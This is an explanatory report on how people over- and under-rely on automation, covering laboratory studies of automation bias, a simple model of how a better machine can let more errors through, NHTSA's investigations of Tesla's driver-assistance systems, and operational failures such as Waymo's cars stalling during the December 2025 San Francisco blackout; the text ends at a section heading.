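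The 1992 report appears to describe the first of the two experiments, which involved 24 adults. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in each ten-minute block. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. After the fourth block, people with the variable computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those with the constant computer stayed low. The researchers attributed the difference to people forming a fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way and no longer questioning it.

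The results of this work are more complicated than the lesson usually drawn from it, that people stop watching reliable machines. Among people whose computer's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 87.5% or 56.25% of faults, although with 24 people spread over four schedules, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Whether the reliability stayed constant or varied did matter. The 1993 paper also found that people detected the missed faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, so they were evidently able to watch, but when they had other tasks they gave their attention to the ones the computer was not doing.

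In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate.

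| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly** | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| **Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce** | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| **Wrong instructions followed, of six** | 3.92 | none given |
| **Correct responses to all 100 events** | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid ignored all six wrong instructions, and 23.1% followed every one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which apparently describes the same experiment, reports in its abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true of the events where the aid failed, but the aided group did better over all 100 events, because the aid led to 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed.

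On these figures, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it worked and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it failed, so it would stop helping overall if it failed on about one event in five. This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a less reliable aid. It also counts every event equally, whereas in an aircraft one missed engine warning could matter more than a thousand waypoints reported on time.

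The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated on average that it announced only 81%. They similarly underestimated the accuracy of its instructions. By Lee and See's definition, they trusted the aid too little, but they still followed it when accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

### Why people abandon a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied the opposite failure, relying on automation too little. In some of their experiments, participants forecast from students' applications how well the students had performed on a business degree, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Participants chose whether to stake their pay on the model or on a person. Before choosing, some saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither.

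In experiments comparing a forecasting model with human forecasters, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate. Many rejected it even after seeing it outperform the humans. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) describes the effect as losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Participants tended to think that people could learn from their errors, which may explain why they forgave human mistakes. They saw a series of imperfect forecasts, so the experiments do not show that one visible error destroys trust, although researchers sometimes cite them as proof of this. A single dramatic failure might do as much damage or more, but the experiments did not test this.

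These results seem to contradict Skitka's, perhaps because people had to do different things to rely on the machine. Dietvorst's participants stopped and chose between a model and a person, with the model's mistakes fresh in their minds. Skitka's students were busy steering, and following the aid was the easiest thing to do. It is plausible that people judge machines harshly when they deliberate and rely on them when they are busy, though neither experiment varied both conditions. If so, doctors at the same hospital could vote against buying a diagnostic program and then accept its answers at the end of a long shift.

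### Do a person and an AI system together beat the better of the two?

If people relied on machines only when the machines were right, a person working with a machine would do at least as well as whichever was better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

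Adding an AI system tended to help when people were more accurate than the system, but adding a person to a more accurate system tended to lower its performance. In one experiment, which involved identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the combination 69%. In a task with photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the system 73% and the combination 90%. This is probably because someone who knows a subject well can tell when the system is wrong, while someone who knows less overrules it when it is right.

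Combinations of a person and a machine also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Most oversight arrangements involve decisions, with the machine recommending and the person deciding. Still, comparing the combination with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test, since a buyer may not know in advance which is better. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a safety supervisor, whose purpose may be to prevent one disaster in ten thousand decisions. Such a supervisor could be worth having even if it lowered average accuracy slightly.

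### Reliance on current AI systems

Most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used systems that are now old. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, ran a larger test in October 2025 with 418 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant judged 15 predictions by an AI system about whether a photographed skin lesion was a melanoma. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. In the introduction, one group saw no example predictions, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the system's answer.

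Only the warning about this weakness reliably affected calibration, and only in judgements of individual cases. The set of cases a participant saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they did not have the correct diagnoses and so had little to help them learn when the system was wrong. People who use a skin-checking app at home are often in the same position. The experiment recorded what people thought of each prediction, which can differ from what they do, as Skitka's students showed.

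Ibrahim and colleagues point out that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, state errors as fluently and confidently as correct answers, so the style does not help users spot mistakes. They also looked for overreliance in 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents, using three language models to classify the reports and counting a case only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025. Their share of all incidents did not fall, but it did not rise comparably either. One would expect this pattern if more people were using AI and relying on it about as carelessly as before. The database cannot confirm that explanation, because it contains only reported incidents and does not record how often people used AI without trouble.

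Legal work shows why checking the output may not be enough. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined the rules that New York courts and bar associations have issued for lawyers who use AI. These rules depend on careful human review. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. But if the draft leaves out a decisive precedent, nothing on the page reveals the gap, and the lawyer has no equivalent of the gauge that let Skitka's students catch an omission at a glance. The lawyer can find the missing precedent only by redoing the research that the tool was meant to save.

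There is also some evidence that AI help can prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had never used it. This is similar to Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators, but within a school course.

### How a better machine can let more errors through

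The number of errors that reach the outside world depends on the machine and on its supervisor. If the machine makes *e* errors per 100 hours and the supervisor catches a share *c* of them, the number of uncaught errors is

$$u = e(1-c)$$

Suppose a system errs once per 100 hours and its supervisor catches 95% of the errors, so 0.05 errors per 100 hours get through. The developers then reduce the error rate to one per 1,000 hours. Because errors are now rarer, the supervisor pays less attention and catches only 40% of them. Uncaught errors rise to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 per 100 hours, a fifth more than before the improvement.

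More generally, if the new system errs 1/*k* as often as the old one, the number of uncaught errors rises whenever the new catch rate *c′* satisfies

$$c' < 1 - k(1-c)$$

| Improvement in the machine | Break-even catch rate, if the supervisor used to catch 95% | Break-even catch rate, if the supervisor used to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
| **Errs half as often** | 90% | 98% |
| **Errs a fifth as often** | 75% | 95% |
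| **Errs a tenth as often** | 50% | 90% |
| **Errs a twentieth as often** | 0% | 80% |

In the example, the improvement backfires only if the supervisor's catch rate falls below 50%. A much smaller fall is enough if the machine improves less or the supervisor starts out better. If the machine halves its errors, a drop in the catch rate from 95% to 90% cancels the gain. If the supervisor used to catch 99% of errors, a drop of nine percentage points cancels a tenfold improvement.

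A large enough improvement in the machine always reduces the number of errors that get through, even if the supervisor catches a smaller share of them. If the supervisor used to catch 95% of errors, a machine that errs less than a twentieth as often lets fewer through with no supervisor at all. Smaller improvements also help if the supervisor keeps catching the same share, so it matters what makes that share fall. Inattention is one cause. Another is that developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, so the remaining ones may be harder to spot, even for a fully attentive supervisor.

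The laboratory results give only rough guidance on how far catch rates fall in practice. Students in Skitka's experiment missed 3% of the critical events without an aid and 41% with one, so large drops are possible. The 1992 experiment instead compared a better computer with a worse one, and the number of failures people caught did not differ significantly. Both experiments used systems much less reliable than the one in the example. A researcher would have to watch the improved system for 30,000 hours to observe 30 errors, unless the errors were planted.

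Buyers therefore need to know more than how often a tool fails, but they seldom do. Williams divides the risk from a tool's failures into how often they occur, how serious they are and how likely somebody is to catch them. Studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools make errors, but not how serious those errors are or how easily lawyers detect them. If a law firm learns only that a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, it cannot tell whether fewer will end up in court.

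### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate overreliance?

Aviation Today (2000) said that Skitka's results should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. A sceptic could answer that the participants were students meeting a course requirement, that they had only two five-minute practice runs, and that nobody would die if they missed a gauge. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, though participants were also required to catch anything it missed. Some of what the researchers called complacency may have been participants doing as they were told.

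The instruction cannot explain why people whose computer had constant reliability did worse than those whose computer had variable reliability, since both groups received it. Some laboratory conditions should also make overreliance less likely. Participants knew that the machine would fail, and it failed several times an hour, whereas a supervisor in a real workplace may go months without seeing a failure. Professional pilots have also made errors of both kinds in simulators with automated cockpits. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, which partly supports the sceptic's point about stakes.

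The objection is a strong reason not to apply the percentages to a cockpit or a control room. A 41% miss rate among students is weak evidence of the rate among airline pilots, which could be lower, or higher if failures are much rarer. The objection is weaker against the claim that people miss more when a machine usually does the monitoring, because cases outside the laboratory also support that claim, including the crew of the *Royal Majesty* and drivers who crashed while using driver assistance.

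### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Calibration has become a common goal in research on trust in technology. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about facial recognition for policing and for payments, and proposed ranges for interpreting scores on a trust questionnaire. They generally favour moderate to high trust, and treat complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. They add that scores need interpreting in context. For example, even moderate trust is too much if the system is useless.

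*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that calibration, or matching trust to a tool's ability, suits only some decisions. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the path in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker's trust matched the tool's ability to find the shortest path, but the hiker should have considered whether to take either path, wait or turn back. Measuring calibration requires a known right answer, a fixed set of options and a stable goal, and many decisions outside the laboratory have none of these. An AI system may even change what its user wants, which changes the standard the user should judge it by.

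Defenders of calibration can reply that researchers need only define it better. One group has done so with statistical decision theory, which assigns a value to each outcome and calculates how much reliance would be best. The paper argues that this works only once someone has settled the options and outcomes, which is often the hard part. It recommends judging a decision by the quality of the reasoning, but concedes that most people would find this absurd when the hiker is lying injured.

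The criticism applies most strongly to open-ended advice on medical treatment, careers or personal life. It matters less for a supervisor who has to stop a robot before it hits someone, because there is a right answer and everyone agrees on the goal. But calibrating trust may not be enough there either. Skitka's students already rated the aid as less reliable than it was, so lowering their trust to make them more careful would have made their ratings less accurate. They needed a reason to check the gauges and enough spare attention to do it.

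## What happens when users misunderstand what a driving system can do?

The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid made mistakes. People who buy a car with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while they supervise, seldom learn its limits so directly. The manual lists conditions in which the system may fail, but an owner can drive for years without opening it. Most of what owners believe about the system comes from its name, its advertising, the way it responds to them and how well it has driven. If they overestimate what it can do, they may look away just when they need to intervene.

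### How drivers form a picture of the system

Misunderstanding can begin with a system's name. Tesla, the American electric carmaker, sold two driver-assistance systems as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, while FSD also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Both are Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers generally chose words such as "assist", "sense" or "team".

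From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Later wording was no clearer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, listed 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk. One was the slogan "Drives for You", with a footnote in smaller print about supervision. Another was Musk's reply, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", to a user who asked whether he could text while using FSD. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the car had. NHTSA had not ruled on any of the statements when it sent the letter.

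Drivers also judge what a system can do from how the car behaves. Autopilot resisted when drivers turned the wheel, and stopped steering if they turned it hard enough. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Before a recall in December 2023, some drivers crashed while passing the system's test of whether they were paying attention. A driver who passes that test every day could reasonably conclude that they are paying enough attention.

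Weeks of smooth driving may do the most to persuade drivers that a system is reliable, but they reveal little about rare failures. Suppose a system makes a random error, on average once every 10,000 miles, that would cause a crash if the driver didn't correct it. An owner who drives 1,000 miles a month has a 90% chance of seeing no such error in the first month and a 55% chance of seeing none in six months, even though the car would crash more than once a year on average without the driver's corrections. Most of those miles may also be on the same commute, where the owner learns nothing about how the car handles a fire engine parked across the lane.

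### Mode confusion

A driver who fully understands a system can still be wrong about what it is doing at a given moment. Mode confusion is the belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. Autopilot made this possible because it combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Autosteer could turn off while Traffic-Aware Cruise Control stayed on.

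A driver might be travelling at 70 mph on a motorway with Autosteer and cruise control on. She passes a lorry that is close to the line and pulls the wheel slightly away from it. The pull is strong enough to switch off Autosteer, but cruise control stays on and the car holds its speed. She relaxes her grip and waits for the car to centre itself, but neither she nor the car is steering. If the car points one degree away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways by about 55 centimetres a second, and from the middle of a typical American lane it reaches the line in less than two seconds.

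In the part of its review with the fullest data, NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which drivers "may have" switched off Autosteer without knowing it. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode Autopilot. NHTSA worded its finding cautiously because the logs record force on the wheel, not what the driver believed. A driver who knew Autosteer was off but was slow to take over would leave much the same record.

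Unlike Tesla's system, the rival systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. The imaginary driver would have been right to expect help in one of those cars, so her mistake came partly from Tesla's design. She might have learned about the difference from a clearer manual, but she would still have had to remember it within two seconds.

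### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot after crashes into emergency vehicles, and closed the investigation in April 2024. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They used video, data recorders and logs to review 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts, though they had videos and logs for some.

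NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), sorts 467 of the 956 crashes into three groups. The fuller analysis gives figures for the rest.

| Group | Crashes | What the group mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| **Front of the Tesla hit something in its path** | 211 | The driver's attention and the limits of the car's detection |
| **Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road** | 145 | Use in conditions that Tesla advised against, which the car allowed |
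| **Driver's steering switched off Autosteer** | 111 | Mode confusion and the design that made it possible |
| **Excluded: another vehicle at fault** | 165 | |
| **Excluded: too little information** | 131 | |
| **Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged** | 81 | |
| **Excluded: early version of FSD** | 75 | |
| **Excluded: other** | 37 | |

About a quarter of the crashes that people had linked to Autopilot were another vehicle's fault, were unrelated to the investigation, or happened without Autopilot fully engaged.

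Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211 crashes. An attentive driver would have seen it at least ten seconds before impact in 19 cases, between five and ten seconds before in 40, between two and five seconds before in 42, and less than two seconds before in only eight. At 70 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 117 metres to stop. A car travelling at that speed covers about 156 metres in five seconds, so five seconds would usually have been enough even if the obstacle was stationary. In one fatal crash, at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

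In the 135 incidents where the data showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. These percentages cannot measure how inattentive Autopilot users are, because a driver who brakes early usually avoids the crash and never enters the sample. How long the hazards were visible is better evidence, because it shows that a driver who was watching could have avoided many of these crashes.

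A driver can also fail to watch the road without misunderstanding the system. Some of these drivers may have believed that the car would stop for a lorry, while others may have known that it might not and looked at their phones anyway. NHTSA nevertheless concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that this gap led to foreseeable misuse. It based this conclusion on the crashes, assessments by its human-factors specialists, published research and tests of rival cars. The evidence it lists includes no interviews or questionnaires about drivers' beliefs, so the gap in expectations is a plausible inference that NHTSA did not measure directly.

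NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving with weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Either choice alone might have been acceptable, since a car that constantly needs help keeps its driver busy, and a car that drives smoothly can still be safe if it has strong checks on the driver's attention. By Bainbridge's argument about monitoring, the combination would cause trouble even if every owner had read the manual. The drivers were responsible for their lapses, but Tesla had made those lapses more likely. In the Benavides case, a Florida jury later divided the blame between the driver and the company.

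Tesla accepted part of this criticism in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars and stated that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse in certain circumstances. The remedy was a software update meant to strengthen the warnings and reduce mode confusion. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a query into whether the update worked. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update, and noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let them reverse it. Drivers who most overrate the system are the least likely to use an optional safeguard, because they see little need for it.

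### What drivers say they believe

Surveys provide more direct evidence about beliefs than crash records do. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, analyses a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems. The drivers were told the systems' names but not which companies made them, so any difference in their answers must come from the name itself or from what they had already heard about it. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Most respondents did not own a car with such a system, however, and experience might correct owners' beliefs.

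A later survey by the same institute suggests that many do not. For *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) questioned about 600 regular users of three systems. Among Autopilot users, 42% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera checks where they are looking. Its users were at least as comfortable as Autopilot users treating the car as self-driving, although the name "Super Cruise" implies less automation. A name can mislead people, but the experience of hands-free driving may matter as much. The survey measured self-reported comfort, not how many users would fail to react in an emergency.

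California challenged the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" under its advertising law. In November 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of describing its cars as though they could drive themselves. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both names for years and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that both names were misleading.

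The DMV adopted that conclusion in December 2025 but softened the proposed penalty, which was to suspend Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars for 30 days. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed the other system Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In February 2026 the department confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Carscoops (2026) reported that Tesla had discontinued the feature itself in the United States and Canada.

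Tesla had also sued to overturn the ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* describes Tesla's argument that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. The argument has some force as a point about evidence, because a judge can find a phrase misleading by comparing it with what the car does, without counting how many buyers misread it. Teoh's survey provides some evidence of confusion about "Autopilot", but its questions covered safe behaviour, not what people understood when they bought a car. Neither the ruling nor the survey shows that a different name would have prevented a particular crash.

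### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

The 2026 investigation of FSD concerns a limit that drivers may be unable to see. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. It added degradation detection software, which is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and then warn the driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in such conditions. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and had moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers up to 3.2 million vehicles and can lead to a recall.

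Most of the findings so far concern the technology. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either did not detect the conditions that impaired its view or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Instructing drivers would not correct either fault.

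Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Associated Press (2026) reported that, according to Tesla, newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA states only that the update "may have affected" three of them. Even if it would have prevented those three, six crashes remain. NHTSA also suspected that there were others, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a consistent search for crashes.

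The warnings matter in this case because they affect what drivers understand. In its July letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Tesla could fairly answer that drivers can see thick fog for themselves and should then take over. That answer is weaker for glare or dust, because a driver who can still make out the road can't judge how much the cameras have lost. Musk had also written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed him would take the absence of a warning as confirmation that FSD could handle the conditions.

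In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people stop responding to alarms that sound too often, as Parasuraman and Riley argued. NHTSA asked Tesla for the reason, for any tests of how the change affected drivers, and for any research into what consumers understand about the system in poor visibility. Such research, if it exists, would be better evidence of a gap in understanding than anything investigators can reconstruct from a crash.

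NHTSA's other large investigation of FSD is almost entirely about the technology. It covers 58 incidents in which cars using FSD reportedly broke traffic laws. According to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the agency said that the system had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". A supervising driver might have prevented some of these violations, but only by correcting the system's error.

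### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla says it tells drivers what the systems require. Both need "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, and neither makes the car autonomous, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. Tesla also argues that its systems make driving safer overall. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2024, it counted one crash for about every 7 million miles driven in its cars with Autopilot in use and one for about every 1.3 million miles without it.

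People use driver assistance mostly where driving is easier, so that difference doesn't show that the system prevents enough crashes to outweigh the harm from occasional misunderstandings. Suppose, in an invented example, that cars crash once in 4 million miles on motorways and once in 1 million on other roads, and that the system changes neither figure. If 90% of the miles with the system are on motorways, against 25% of the miles without it, cars will crash once in about 3.1 million miles with the system and once in about 1.2 million without it. Driving with the system would appear about two and a half times as safe, only because of where people used it.

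A second difficulty is that Tesla's crash counts are incomplete. NHTSA explained that the company mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes could therefore make Tesla look more than five times safer than it is. Tesla may also receive no data if the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no automatic notice. These gaps matter less when Tesla compares its own cars with and without the system, since they affect both groups.

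Crude crash counts can also be unfair to Tesla. Most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned learn of crashes mainly from customer claims, so Tesla may report more crashes partly because its cars transmit more data. NHTSA therefore looked at how each crash happened rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates. A fair test would compare similar drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with and without the system. It would still measure the car and driver together, so a good result would not mean that drivers understood the system. They might wrongly believe that it makes few errors and still correct its errors well enough.

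### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction where it should have turned right and crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that he had been using the car's self-driving software. Many people would have found the cause obvious, given the death, the driver's account and the federal investigation into the software.

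The car's data was evidence against that explanation. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account published on 15 July, confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD but found that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a limit of 30, in daylight, on a dry road. Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI software had correctly said on social media that the driver overrode FSD in this way, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

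The finding makes it unlikely that FSD caused the car to speed down the street, but it does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, or there may be another reason, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. If he misunderstood what the car would do with his foot on the accelerator, the crash would be a case of mode confusion. Until the reason is known, the crash is not evidence for or against the claim that drivers overrate the system.

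On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. His account suggests overreliance, but investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

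The car's logs can often settle that question, but the manufacturer usually sees them long before the public. After the Katy crash, Tesla could announce within days what the NTSB took almost four weeks to confirm. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on further deaths with one of the systems listed as engaged, and on federal records with details blacked out. The system was also engaged in the car at Katy, so outsiders need the missing details before they can blame either the driver or the software.

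## How can the operating organisation make a tested system unsafe?

A company that runs a fleet of driverless cars can endanger more people than a driver who overrates driver assistance, because its decisions affect hundreds of cars at once. It decides how many staff respond when cars need help, how to train those staff, and when to take the cars off the road. Tests of a car usually treat these arrangements as operating assumptions, but the company can change them afterwards without altering the car.

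Suppose a hospital's delivery robot calls a porter whenever something blocks its way. During the trials, each floor had a porter, who freed the robot within a minute. The hospital then assigns one porter to four floors, and a robot that stops in front of a lift may stay there for fifteen minutes. A new porter may not know how to release its brakes. If managers judge porters by the number of deliveries, the porters have a reason to clear the robot's warnings without checking the cause. The robot's test results are still accurate for the trial conditions, but the hospital no longer operates under those conditions.

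### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why such changes tend to reduce safety. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, staff have more work than they will accept, or accidents happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both pressures push the work towards the boundary where accidents happen.

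Work can drift closer to an accident with little to correct it, because managers immediately see a saving and staff feel a lighter load, while nobody can see how close the accident is. Backup safeguards make the danger even harder to notice, because when one lapses, the others still prevent the accident. Several departments can each let a safeguard lapse while reasonably relying on the rest, until none is left to stop an ordinary mistake from causing an accident.

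The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different mechanism in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in a booster rocket joint. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. They first treated the damage as a problem, analysed it, and concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin. When the next flights returned safely, that became a reason to accept further damage. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

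Rasmussen describes people's practice moving away from the standard, while Vaughan describes a change in the standard itself. An inspector who compares daily work with the written rules could therefore notice the change Rasmussen describes but miss the one Vaughan describes, because the work would still comply with the rules.

Both accounts are easier to apply after an accident than before one. Organisations cut costs and accept small deviations all the time, mostly without disaster, and an investigator who knows a disaster happened will usually find some drift leading up to it. The accounts are most useful when used to identify a particular change and the safeguard it weakened.

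### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days later. Sometimes, however, a car sent a request to Waymo's remote assistance staff to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff respond to specific questions and that the car may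 reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies and driverless passenger services in the state. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

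*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to let other crews through. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met another Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At a second fire, a Waymo car blocked the street to another unit after the first crew had arrived. Stationary cars also held up public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

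During San Francisco's power outages, dispatchers on the city's emergency line called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, began texting Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 pm about a car in the way of a fire engine. Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm.

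Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many cars as were there. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. The city's count is probably too low, because staff had more urgent work than filing reports during the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

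### How a backlog builds up

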